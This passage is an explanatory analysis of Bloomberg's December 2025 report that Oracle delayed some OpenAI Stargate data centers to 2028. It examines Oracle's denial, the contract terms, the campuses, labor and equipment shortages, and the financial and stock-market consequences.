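# Reported Delays to the Data Centers Oracle Is Building for OpenAI

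## The contract, Bloomberg's report and Oracle's denial

On 12 December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back the completion of some of the data centers it is developing for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 (Bloomberg Law, *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028*, 2025). Bloomberg's sources mainly blamed shortages of labor and materials. The same day, Oracle denied that any site it needed for its contract was late, but its shares still fell.

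The data centers are part of Stargate, a program to build very large AI data centers. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced it at the White House in January 2025, with a target of $500 billion of investment and 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and the industry uses it to measure the size of a campus, which is a site with several buildings that share power and cooling.

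OpenAI buys computing from Oracle, which buys most of the chips and other equipment needed to supply it. Developers build the campuses and lease them to Oracle. Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, told analysts on 10 December that the leases cover land, buildings and power, and that Oracle pays nothing on them until it receives the finished data center, according to the transcript in AllMind's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. The equipment goes in very late, so a "completion date" might mean the day a developer hands over a building or the day, some months later, when OpenAI can run its models there.

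### The contract and its dates

Sources date the contract differently because it became public in pieces. In June 2025 Oracle told securities regulators that one new cloud contract would bring in more than $30 billion a year starting in its fiscal 2028, as Fierce Network's *Oracle poised for explosive growth with $30B cloud deal* reported. Oracle did not name the customer. Its fiscal year ends in May, as Fortune (2025) noted, so fiscal 2028 begins in June 2027. (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) has fiscal 2027 instead, which looks like a slip, since Fierce Network quoted the filing directly.)

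OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), dated 22 July, announced an agreement for 4.5 GW in addition to the campus already under construction at Abilene, Texas, but gave no price. ETCentric's *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract* identified this as the contract in Oracle's filing. On 10 September, the Wall Street Journal reported a price of $300 billion over five years, beginning in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) put the value above $300 billion "over the next five years" and the capacity at "up to" 4.5 GW. The five years would end in 2030 if counted from the announcement or in 2032 if counted from the reported start, and the companies have not clarified which is correct.

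This is why reports on the same contract give different dates. Bloomberg placed the signing in the summer, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages* placed it in July, and Ashraf (2025), in *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*, wrote of a deal struck in September.

Whether Oracle is late depends on the date by which its contract requires it to deliver a given amount of capacity to OpenAI, and neither company has published that date. The reported start in 2027 only loosely limits what it could be. If OpenAI begins to pay in 2027, Oracle presumably owes it some capacity that year, but perhaps not much. A total of $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, about twice the figure in the June filing, which suggests that payments rise as buildings open. SiliconANGLE also expected the revenue to rise each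 year with new capacity. Such a contract could leave much of the capacity due in 2028 or later.

Oracle's own accounts are consistent with this. According to TechRadar, Oracle reported for the quarter that ended on 30 November 2025 that leases it had signed but not yet begun would generally start between the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028, which means between December 2025 and May 2028 at the latest. That range covers data centers for all of Oracle's customers, so it does not give a date for any one campus.

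### The campuses

Oracle is equipping five campuses for OpenAI. The sizes below are estimates of total power from the survey *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and public records.

| Campus | Developer | Estimated total power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 GW |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Stack Infrastructure | 2.2 GW |
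| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW |

Neither Bloomberg's report nor Oracle's denial concerns SoftBank's two Stargate sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. Oracle's Abilene site predates the 4.5 GW agreement, so only the other four campuses count towards it.

Their estimated power adds up to 6.9 GW, about half as much again as OpenAI's 4.5 GW, but Oracle may have less to spare than this suggests because the two figures may not measure the same thing. Epoch AI counts all the electricity a site draws, including cooling and lighting, while companies often state only the power that reaches the computers (IT power). Vantage gives Shackelford County as 1.4 GW of IT power, from which Epoch AI estimated 2 GW in total. OpenAI has not specified which measure it uses.

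One of the four, the Port Washington campus, already had a public completion date of 2028. OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage announced that date on 22 October 2025, seven weeks before Bloomberg's story, in a release published by Vantage's investor DigitalBridge (2025). They gave the campus's size as close to a gigawatt. If Port Washington was among the sites Bloomberg's sources had in mind, its completion date must have changed before the companies announced it.

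### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg attributed its account to "people familiar with the work", who would not give their names because the schedules were private. They said "some" of the data centers were delayed, "largely" because of labor and material shortages. Bloomberg added that the timelines remained ambitious even with the delays. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg also reported that the projects' overall scope was unchanged. Tom's Hardware noted that "materials" was unclear and could mean building materials, equipment for the data centers, or supplies for the infrastructure around them.

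Bloomberg did not identify the sites, the capacity affected or the number of months. The phrase "to 2028 from 2027" could describe a delay of a few weeks, from December 2027 to January 2028, or of nearly two years, from January 2027 to December 2028. Reuters paraphrased the change as "a year later than planned", in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle denies report on OpenAI data center delays* (2025), and Tom's Hardware wrote of possibly a year or more. Neither offered evidence for the length of the delay beyond the two calendar years.

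It is also unclear what had to be complete. As of July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists filings with the Texas licensing regulator for the ten buildings in Shackelford County. In those filings, construction ends on dates from February 2027 to May 2028, with seven of the buildings finished in 2027. Epoch AI adds six months to each date for installing and testing equipment, which puts only three buildings in operation by the end of 2027. The campus can therefore count as a 2027 or a 2028 project, depending on whether completion means the first building or the last, and whether it means the end of construction or the start of operation.

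In *Oracle's collapsing stock*, Roytburg (2025) quoted Jonathan Koomey, a data-center researcher who has advised utilities, IBM and the chipmaker AMD. Koomey thought Project Jupiter in New Mexico was a likely candidate for one of the unnamed sites, and he found the reported shortages "perfectly plausible". He said large transformers can take four to five years to arrive and industrial gas turbines six or seven, and that paying more does not quickly expand factory capacity. His reasoning fits Project Jupiter, a huge campus that then planned to run on its own gas plants. But he was reasoning from general industry conditions, and Roytburg did not indicate that he knew Oracle's schedule. Later trouble at the site does not confirm his guess either. Oracle's September 2026 notice to the developer, covered in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays*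 (2026), concerned delays in securing power and came nine months after the original report.

Michigan is another possibility, though the evidence is about as thin. Days after Bloomberg's story, the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl had walked away from talks about funding a planned Oracle data center there. Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025) cites an unnamed person who attributed this partly to worry over possible delays. Blue Owl also disliked the lease and debt terms. Oracle replied that its investment discussions were on schedule and did not involve Blue Owl. Even if Blue Owl was worried about delays, that would not show that the site's completion date had moved.

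### Oracle's denial

Michael Egbert, an Oracle spokesperson, responded by email. Several outlets printed only part of his statement, and Ashraf gave the fullest text in an article for the investor site Stocktwits.

Egbert began by saying that Oracle and OpenAI had jointly agreed on sites and delivery timelines "following execution of the agreement", meaning after they signed the contract. Egbert did not disclose when they settled on the sites and timelines, or whether they had changed them since.

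Egbert then said there had been "no delays to any sites required to meet our contractual commitments". This denial covers only the sites Oracle needs to fulfill the contract and does not rule out delays at others. Ashraf omits this limit in a summary a few lines above the full quotation, writing that Oracle denied delays "to any sites".

He added that "all milestones remain on track". This statement is not limited in the same way, but Egbert did not say which schedule the milestones were measured against. If the companies had moved a date in the autumn, work that met the new date would have counted as on track in December.

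Finally, Egbert expressed confidence in Oracle's ability to carry out "both our contractual commitments and future expansion plans". Oracle evidently distinguishes the work it owes from the work it hopes to do, and Egbert denied delays only to the work it owes.

Egbert's statement did not mention 2027, 2028, labor or materials. Oracle also gave no timeline for switching on OpenAI's capacity (TechCentral.ie, *Oracle soothes concerns over data centre delays*, 2025). The bank RBC Capital told clients that it had confirmed with Oracle's management that there was no delay, but this adds little because the information still came from Oracle.

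News coverage of the denial also cited remarks that Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, had made on the 10 December call. He told analysts that Abilene was "on track" and that Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips there. Each GB200 contains two graphics processors and one central processor, so Tom's Hardware put the total at nearly 200,000 graphics processors. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 graphics processors for each of Abilene's eight buildings. Oracle had therefore delivered a little under half of the planned 400,000. Magouyrk also said that Oracle had handed over close to 400 megawatts (0.4 GW) of capacity to customers worldwide in the previous quarter.

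Abilene is evidence that Oracle can equip a large campus, but it has little bearing on Bloomberg's claim because the site was about a year and a half into construction and lies outside the 4.5 GW agreement.

Magouyrk also told analysts that before Oracle accepts a customer's contract, it examines the land and power for the buildings, the supply of components and the cost of labor in every phase of construction. This is slightly at odds with Egbert's account, in which the companies chose the sites after they had signed. The two can be reconciled, since OpenAI and its partners had been reviewing more than 300 site proposals since January, and Oracle may well have already had a shortlist. Still, checking a shortlist protects less against a local shortage of electricians than checking the site where they will work.

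### Four readings of the two statements

Of the likely explanations, only an error by Bloomberg's sources would mean that Bloomberg and Oracle contradict each other. The sources were anonymous and named no site, so outsiders could not check their claims. Egbert could have said that no completion date had moved from 2027 to 2028, but he did not. This is only weak evidence that the sources were right, because companies tend to word such statements narrowly. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected all four new campuses to be completed in the last quarter of 2028, which matches the later date in Bloomberg's report but does not establish that anyone had planned on 2027.

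Another possibility is that Oracle's internal targets slipped while the contract dates did not change. Builders often aim to finish early to leave time for problems, so Oracle might have aimed for 2027 while owing the capacity in 2028. Bloomberg's sources were discussing "private schedules", a phrase that fits internal targets, and a contract whose payments grow over several years would leave room for such a gap. For Egbert's statement to be true as well, "delays" and "milestones" must refer to the contract's dates, which is a natural usage for a company spokesperson, though not for a site manager.

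OpenAI may also have agreed to later dates. This would fit the phrase "jointly agreed" well, because a building that opens in 2028 is on time if the customer has accepted that date, though people who remember the old plan could still truthfully call it delayed. However, Egbert said the companies established their timelines after signing, and he did not mention a revision. For this explanation to hold, either he left the revision out or the 2027 dates were provisional and predated the joint schedule.

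The remaining possibility is that "required" is meant literally, and the late sites fall outside what Oracle needs for the contract. OpenAI's figures allow for this. In September it estimated that the new sites in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest, together with a possible 0.6 GW expansion near Abilene, could deliver over 5.5 GW, against a contract for up to 4.5 GW. In October it added Michigan, at more than 1 GW. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported the following March that the Abilene expansion had been abandoned, but even without it, well over 1 GW is left to spare, about the size of one campus. It is hard to identify a whole campus as surplus, however, because OpenAI's October announcement, *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025), included both Michigan and Wisconsin in the 4.5 GW partnership. The spare capacity may instead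 consist of the last buildings on several campuses, which would be equally consistent with Bloomberg's "some" and Egbert's "future expansion plans".

Both statements can be true on any of these last three accounts, and more than one of the accounts could be correct. For example, Oracle could have moved an internal target at one campus and agreed a new date with OpenAI at another. The wording of the statements is not enough to determine which accounts are correct. The contract's delivery schedule could show this, and OpenAI has it, but OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters on the day of the report and, according to TechCentral.ie, declined to comment.

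## How shortages of labor, equipment and power delay a data center

The shortages of labor and materials that Bloomberg's sources blamed for the delays extended across the United States in 2025 and 2026. A shortage moves a project's completion date only if it holds up the task that the remaining work depends on. On a large campus, that could be anything from getting a gas permit to installing the last row of chillers.

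### From bare land to a working campus

A developer first needs land, permits and a source of power. A data center can take more than four years to finish after the land is bought, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts, and they discount any project that has not secured at least two of land, permits and power. Local opposition and incomplete permit applications usually cause the delays at this stage.

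The shell (foundations, frame, walls and roof) tends to go up quickly unless the weather is bad. Fitting it out takes longer, because electricians must install the switchgear and cabling while other crews put in chillers, pumps and pipes. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast and prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the work by satellite. The shell went up very fast, but late suppliers added two months. In mid-December 2025, workers were still installing the chillers for the second half of the building. The job took ten or eleven months, which the analysts still consider very fast for the industry.

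Meanwhile, the utility builds a substation and power lines, or the developer builds a power plant on the site. According to the same analysts, a grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. When a site first receives power, it may get only part of what the campus needs, so it cannot necessarily run all its computers.

The chips go in once a hall has power and cooling. They can arrive late, and a new chip can force changes to the building. Core Scientific, which was preparing a site in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave, said one reason for its delay was a redesign connected with Nvidia's GB200 chip. Oracle installed the same chip at Abilene.

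The last step is commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and computers together. In its satellite-based estimates, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for interior work, racks and networking. It allows more time if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

### Why the latest stream sets the date

Much of this work runs in parallel, so the durations do not simply add up. A rough formula is:

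**finish = the latest of (shell and fit-out, equipment, power) + commissioning**

"Equipment" is complete here when the major items are on site and installed. Whichever of the three streams finishes last sets the completion date, and the other two can slip somewhat without delaying it.

In a hypothetical project, the building's shell and fit-out, apart from the switchgear, will be ready at the end of July 2027. The switchgear should arrive at the end of May and takes two months to install, so it will also be ready at the end of July. Power arrives in June, so the three months of commissioning can start at the end of July and the handover follows at the end of October. If the switchgear arrives six months late, installation runs until the end of January 2028 and the handover slips to the end of April.

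The same late delivery does less harm if the power is also slow. All dates in the table are month ends.

| Power arrives | Handover with switchgear on time | Handover with switchgear six months late | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | October 2027 | April 2028 | 6 months |
| October 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 | 3 months |
| March 2028 | June 2028 | June 2028 | None |

In the last row, the switchgear is late but still ready two months before the electricity, so ordering it sooner would not have made the data center ready any earlier.

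The formula has no separate stream for labor because a shortage of electricians slows the fit-out, the installation of equipment and the commissioning. People on a site can correctly report such a shortage but wrongly blame it for moving the completion date, if the power was going to arrive even later. The formula also treats the streams as independent, which is too optimistic. A crew with no switchgear to install may leave for another job, and the developer then has to wait for both the switchgear and a crew.

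### Electricians

The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) reports that 81% of construction firms with openings for electricians had difficulty filling them, the highest share for any craft. Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42% of all firms, compared with 29% for electrical equipment and 26% for other materials. These are not delay rates for data centers, since only 28% of the firms had worked on one in the previous year. Among those that had, the most common main challenge was the supply of workers or subcontractors.

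By one measure, the need for new construction workers has been shrinking. NCCER's *Construction Needs 349K New Workers in 2026* (2026) reported that the Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated the industry needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026, down from 439,000 a year earlier and 546,000 in 2023. The group's economist attributed the remaining need mainly to retirements and to demand from projects such as data centers and chip factories. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 72,700 openings for electricians a year from 2025 to 2035. This figure measures hiring, not unfilled jobs, and many of the openings will come from people retiring or changing occupation.

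Data centers need electricians more than most buildings do. Electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of their construction cost, according to the electricians' union, cited in *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026). Applications for commercial apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than there were places. An apprenticeship lasts four to five years, so someone who began when OpenAI and Oracle announced their 4.5 GW agreement in July 2025 would qualify in 2029 or 2030. Apprentices do useful work before they qualify, but they cannot replace experienced electricians on a campus due in 2027 or 2028. Oracle told Fore that its projects were "on schedule and on plan" and that it would invest in local training.

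Remote sites make the labor shortage worse. A Pew Research Center analysis found that 67% of data centers planned or under construction are in rural areas, while 87% of existing ones are in urban areas, according to EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution*. Few rural counties can supply the hundreds of electricians that each large project needs for a year or more, so contractors bring in traveling crews. Helix Electric moves a national group from one major project to the next, and some specialist teams only connect medium-voltage cables. A campus in Wisconsin can therefore compete with one in New Mexico for the same workers.

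Data centers around Abilene also compete with local businesses for workers. Scotty Wristen, who runs an electrical firm there and can afford to pay $20 an hour, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he had lost five workers to data centers paying $35 plus overtime and expenses. A local builder said his houses now took two months longer. Electricians are scarce there, but the data center outbid local employers, so the shortage delayed houses instead. Offering higher pay is less effective when the competitor is another data center, and Vantage is building a second campus for Oracle in Shackelford County, just northeast of Abilene.

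### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Bloomberg's "materials" may or may not have included electrical equipment, which has the longest waits. The averages below come from a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie for the second quarter of 2025, reported in its *Mind the gap* and in Power Magazine. The later figures come from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* and, for turbines, Jaffe (2026).

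| Equipment | What it does | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Lowers the grid's high voltage at the substation | 128 weeks on average in 2025; three to five years for the biggest in 2026 |
| Generator step-up transformer | Raises the voltage of a power plant's output | 144 weeks on average in 2025 |
| Switchgear | Routes power and isolates faults | 44 weeks on average in 2025; some suppliers sold out through 2028 |
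| Gas turbine | Generates electricity, on the site if necessary | GE Vernova deliveries now slated for 2031 |

The American Public Power Association cites a Wood Mackenzie report that puts lead times for critical data center equipment at 18 to 36 months in 2026. The lead time for switchgear was 44 weeks a year earlier, so it appears to have grown much longer, though the two figures may not cover the same products. Knuhtsen and colleagues thought lead times had stabilized somewhat by June 2026. They also found that the tap-changer bushing, a component inside large transformers, had a quoted wait of three to five years, and a transformer cannot ship without it.

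The wait for turbines is long because orders far exceed output. GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026) reports 116 GW under contract, made up of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations for production slots. The company shipped 3 GW in the quarter. At that pace, delivering all 116 GW would take almost ten years, so a delivery date of 2031 presumably assumes much higher output.

These waits make Bloomberg's dates plausible. After an average wait, a large transformer ordered on 22 July 2025, the day OpenAI announced the 4.5 GW agreement, would have arrived in the first week of January 2028. Switchgear ordered the same day would have arrived in May 2026. A campus without earlier orders would therefore have struggled to open in 2027. Oracle's campuses may have had such orders, because developers and utilities often order before they have a customer or hold slots that they can assign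 to any site. Neither Oracle nor its developers have published their order dates.

### How often data centers finish late

The most widely quoted estimate of data center delays comes from the research firm Sightline Climate. Wang (2026) reported in *Data center outlook* that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed, and forecast that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late. Latitude Media (2026) instead gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects. Wang expected the 2026 delays because only about 5 GW of the at least 16 GW due worldwide that year was under construction, and building typically takes 12 to 18 months.

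Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the forecast, arguing that Sightline's list leans towards speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026. In their satellite data, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. A count by SynMax, another satellite firm, also suggests that Sightline's data misses some capacity. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) puts additions in 2025 at about 11 GW in the United States alone, whereas Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives Sightline's total for that year as nearly 6 GW.

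The best test of announced dates also comes from SynMax, though the company sells forecasts and has an interest in showing that other people's dates are poor. *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* checked a September 2025 list of 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW came online on time, but projects missing from the list brought the total to about 10 GW. The list's total was therefore nearly right, but claims about particular campuses, like Bloomberg's, depend on the individual dates, which were right for only about half the listed capacity.

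Oracle's campuses should have a better than even chance of avoiding delays, since they had a customer and well-funded developers. However, no one has published a separate delay rate for such projects, and Knuhtsen and colleagues count Oracle's New Mexico campus among the real delays.

Build times vary just as widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, based partly on projected dates. Within that range, a campus that broke ground in October 2025 would reach 1 GW between October 2026 and spring 2029, so neither 2027 nor 2028 would be unusual. The shortest time is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, in Memphis. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, that site reached 200 MW in six months, while comparable sites built by firms such as Oracle,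 Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months.

Some reported delays do not affect construction. In July 2026 OpenAI and the utility Georgia Power announced Project Camellia, a $20 billion data center near Savannah that does not involve Oracle, with development to start in 2028 (WSB-TV, *OpenAI plans massive data center facility in Georgia*, 2026). Three weeks later, a headline read *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026). State regulators had signaled they would object to the 25-year power contract, and Georgia Power had postponed the contract's start by 12 days to satisfy them. The regulator's staff approved the contract that month with added protections for other customers (Kann and Swartz, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*, 2026). With development still more than a year away, the 12-day postponement, like the late switchgear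 in the last row of the hypothetical example, probably did not delay the project. The project still had to go through a county site-plan review.

### What developers can do about shortages

Developers have ways around most of these shortages, and record construction in 2025 suggests that these methods work. SynMax found that the median construction time for projects due that year was five months shorter than before, and that large sites took no longer to build than small ones.

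The simplest remedy is to spend more. Higher wages, housing and free meals attract crews to remote sites, and a deposit of 10% to 15% now commonly holds a place in the queue for on-site power equipment. This spending moves one buyer ahead of another but does not add electricians or factories, and new factories take years to open. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028. Ordering early is more useful, and the largest companies now reserve transformers and switchgear well before the walls go up, but this does not help a developer that is already late. Some developers buy from several suppliers and use whatever arrives first. EC&M notes that they must then make the different manufacturers' equipment work together, which can lengthen commissioning, the only stage that does not overlap with any other.

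Prefabrication moves electrical work into factories, where it is easier to find and keep workers, and cuts the number needed on site. It can reduce the time needed to build the shell and complete much of the fit-out, but the factory still needs the same breakers and transformers, and DataOne's chillers were late anyway. Meta went further in 2025 and put chips in fabric tents before the permanent buildings were finished. That produced the fastest project in SynMax's data, but Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry average.

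Building a campus in phases lets the first capacity open sooner but doesn't change when the last building is finished. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus to open its first phase in March 2026 and its last in September 2027. Phased construction suits a contract whose payments grow as buildings open, as OpenAI's probably do. It also lets a company report that a campus is running while much of it is still under construction.

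Generating power on site can avoid years of waiting for the grid. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Abilene was to start on its own gas plant and connect to the grid later. But a developer that needs new turbines faces another long wait, and also needs an air permit and a gas pipeline. Fuel cells avoid the wait for turbines, but those that run on natural gas still need a pipeline.

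## What a late data center costs Oracle, and how investors reacted

A late data center hurts Oracle because the company spends heavily before its customers pay. Oracle first borrows money, orders chips and signs leases, and it earns revenue from its backlog of signed contracts only as it delivers working capacity. Oracle's *Annual Report* (2026) warns that the company's data centers may require "significant cash outlays before, or in excess of" the revenue they bring in.

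The cost depends on whether the delay comes before or after the developer hands over the building. Before the handover, Oracle owes no rent and may be able to put off buying some of the chips, but it still pays interest on what it has borrowed, and any chips that have already arrived lose value in storage. After the handover, Oracle pays rent and running costs on a building that earns nothing. Oracle told investors that late components could leave it in this position and that it could also face penalties in some cases. Shortages of electricians or switchgear mostly cause delays while the developer is still building, so the delays Bloomberg reported probably cost Oracle less than delays after the handover would.

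### Oracle's finances in December 2025

Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly filing with US securities regulators, reported a backlog of $523.3 billion on 30 November 2025. Oracle expected to book about 10% of this as revenue within a year, 30% in the two years after that, 35% in the next two, and the rest later. The 30% is roughly $157 billion and covers December 2026 to November 2028, which includes nearly all of the period in Bloomberg's report.

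The same filing disclosed $248 billion in lease commitments, which are rent for buildings that Oracle did not yet occupy. The figure had been $100 billion a quarter earlier, according to *Oracle Lease Commits* by CreditSights, a credit research firm. The new figure came out on 11 December, the day after Oracle's results and analyst call. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that two CreditSights analysts called it a "bombshell". The leases run for 15 to 19 years, so the rent would average about $13 billion to $17 billion a year, between a fifth and a quarter of the $67 billion in revenue that Oracle expected for the fiscal year. None of the commitments were on the balance sheet yet, because the leases had not begun.

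Oracle was also spending faster than it had planned. Ford and King (2025), in *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*, reported that executives had raised their forecast for capital spending in the year to May 2026 by $15 billion since September, to about $50 billion. Capital spending in the latest quarter was about $12 billion, while analysts had expected $8.25 billion. Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was minus $10 billion for the quarter. Oracle had about $108 billion of debt and $19 billion in cash.

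### How much revenue a delay postpones

Neither company has published a price per gigawatt, but the reported size of the contract gives a rough one:

**$300 billion ÷ (4.5 GW × 5 years) = about $13.3 billion per GW per year**

This assumes that the reported total is right, that every gigawatt costs the same, and that OpenAI has the full 4.5 GW for all five years. The last assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the campuses open building by building. If OpenAI had an average of 3 GW over the five years, the price would be $20 billion per GW per year, and every figure in the table below would be 50% higher.

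| Late capacity | Length of delay | Revenue postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1 month | $1.1 billion |
| 0.9 GW | 6 months | $6.0 billion |
| 1 GW | 12 months | $13.3 billion |
| 1 GW | 23 months | $25.6 billion |

For a single 1 GW campus, a delay "to 2028 from 2027" could postpone anywhere from about $1 billion to more than $25 billion in revenue. Even a 12-month delay would shift only about 2.5% of the November backlog. Oracle appears to round its revenue schedule to the nearest 5%, so a shift of that size might not have shown up in its filings.

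Whether Oracle collects all the money depends on contract terms that neither company has published. If OpenAI's five years run from the opening of each building, a late opening delays the payments, but Oracle still receives all of them. If the contract ends on a fixed date, Oracle loses revenue for every month of delay. It would also lose revenue if OpenAI could cancel late capacity and buy it from another provider. Oracle warns in its annual report that delays could postpone revenue and also reduce its sales, but the warning is part of a general list of risks and does not describe the OpenAI contract.

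Postponed revenue also costs Oracle money. Oracle paid 5.2% on the ten-year bonds it sold in September 2025. At that rate, borrowing $13.3 billion costs about $0.7 billion a year. Oracle would not have to borrow the full amount, since it pays no rent on an unfinished building. But the shortfall would last for years, because the missing revenue would arrive only at the end of the contract.

### The fall in Oracle's shares

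By the time Oracle published its results on Wednesday 10 December, its shares had lost about a third of their value since a record high on 10 September. Cloud revenue came in just short of analysts' estimates, and investors also disliked the higher spending. On Thursday the shares closed 11% lower, their biggest one-day fall since January. (McNamee, in *Oracle pushes back some OpenAI data centre projects to 2028*, gives the fall after the results as 16.5%, which does not match the closing price.)

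The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default also rose on Thursday, the day before Bloomberg's story. It rose by as much as 0.17 percentage points, to an intraday peak of around 1.41% of the insured debt a year, or about $141,000 a year for $10 million of debt. That was the highest since April 2009.

Bloomberg reported the delays on Friday. Oracle's shares were down nearly 5% when Babu covered the story for Reuters, before Oracle had responded. They fell as much as 6% around midday before recovering part of the loss, according to Ashraf. They closed more than 4% down, according to Gill (2025) in *Oracle (ORCL) Pushes Back on Report of OpenAI Data Center Delay*, which gives a price of about $190. Oracle's denial may have helped the recovery, but the shares regained less than two percentage points.

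| Time | Change in Oracle's shares from the previous close | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 December | Down 11%, to $198.85 | Close |
| Friday 12 December, 11:03 a.m. in New York | Down 5.3% | Intraday |
| Friday, around midday | Down as much as 6% | Intraday low |
| Friday | Down more than 4% | Close |

Other companies that depend on AI spending also fell. Babu reported intraday losses of 3% to 6% for the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Micron and Arm. A delay at Oracle could plausibly hurt them, since a customer without a finished building can postpone its chip orders. However, the chipmaker Broadcom also disappointed some investors that day. Its chief executive put its backlog of AI orders at $73 billion, and its shares closed more than 11% down, according to Zhitong Finance (2025). The Nasdaq index lost 1.69%.

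These overlapping events make it impossible to isolate the effect of Bloomberg's report. Oracle's shares did worse than the Nasdaq on Friday by a little over two percentage points, but that difference could include some of Broadcom's effect on AI shares, or a late reaction to the $248 billion in leases that Oracle had disclosed only the day before. Most of the week's loss came before the report. Roytburg put the loss for the week at 14%, and the shares had fallen 11% on Thursday alone.

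### Spending and credit ratings in 2026

Oracle's capital spending soon passed the forecast that had alarmed investors. It reached $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, up from $21.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026). Oracle (2026) reported in June that its free cash flow for the year was minus $23.7 billion.

Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the quarter to August 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*. Free cash flow was only minus $5 billion because operations brought in a record $23 billion. Customers had paid some of that in advance, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, so Oracle still owes them computing.

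By June, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts. If a building for one of those customers is late, Oracle has less of its own money tied up in idle chips. But Oracle linked these arrangements mainly to contracts it added to its backlog between December 2025 and May 2026, after it had signed the 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. It has not disclosed whether OpenAI prepays for any of that capacity.

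Deliveries sped up as well. Oracle (2026) reported in September that it had delivered 850 megawatts of capacity in the quarter and more than 300,000 graphics processors since the end of May. That capacity was almost three times the previous quarter's and about twice the 400 megawatts that Magouyrk had reported in December. These totals cover all of Oracle's customers, so an individual OpenAI campus could still be delayed. The backlog had grown to $664 billion.

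On 9 July, the credit rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one notch above junk, and admitted that it had underestimated how much investment the AI business would need, according to PPC Land (2026). It had assumed capital spending of $60 billion for the year to May 2027, but Oracle forecast $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P therefore raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit that year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion. It was also concerned that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog. Ranganathan (2026) reported for Reuters that in early August Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle one notch higher than S&P did, though Moody's had a negative outlook.

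A late campus could contribute to another cut in Oracle's credit rating. S&P said it might lower the rating again if it expected Oracle's debt to stay above 4.5 times its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or if Oracle did not seem on course for positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029. That fiscal year begins in June 2028, so a campus that slips from 2027 to late 2028 would have little time to contribute to that year's cash flow.

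Another S&P downgrade would make Oracle's debt junk, which could raise the cost of building the data centers. Ranganathan found that $14 billion of debt for a data center campus in Michigan and the interest rate on a $10 billion credit line are both explicitly tied to Oracle's rating. Oracle has $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US corporate bond index, more than any non-financial company except Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). By August, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had reached an 18-year high of 2.15 percentage points a year, up from the December peak of about 1.41.

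### Optimistic and pessimistic analysts

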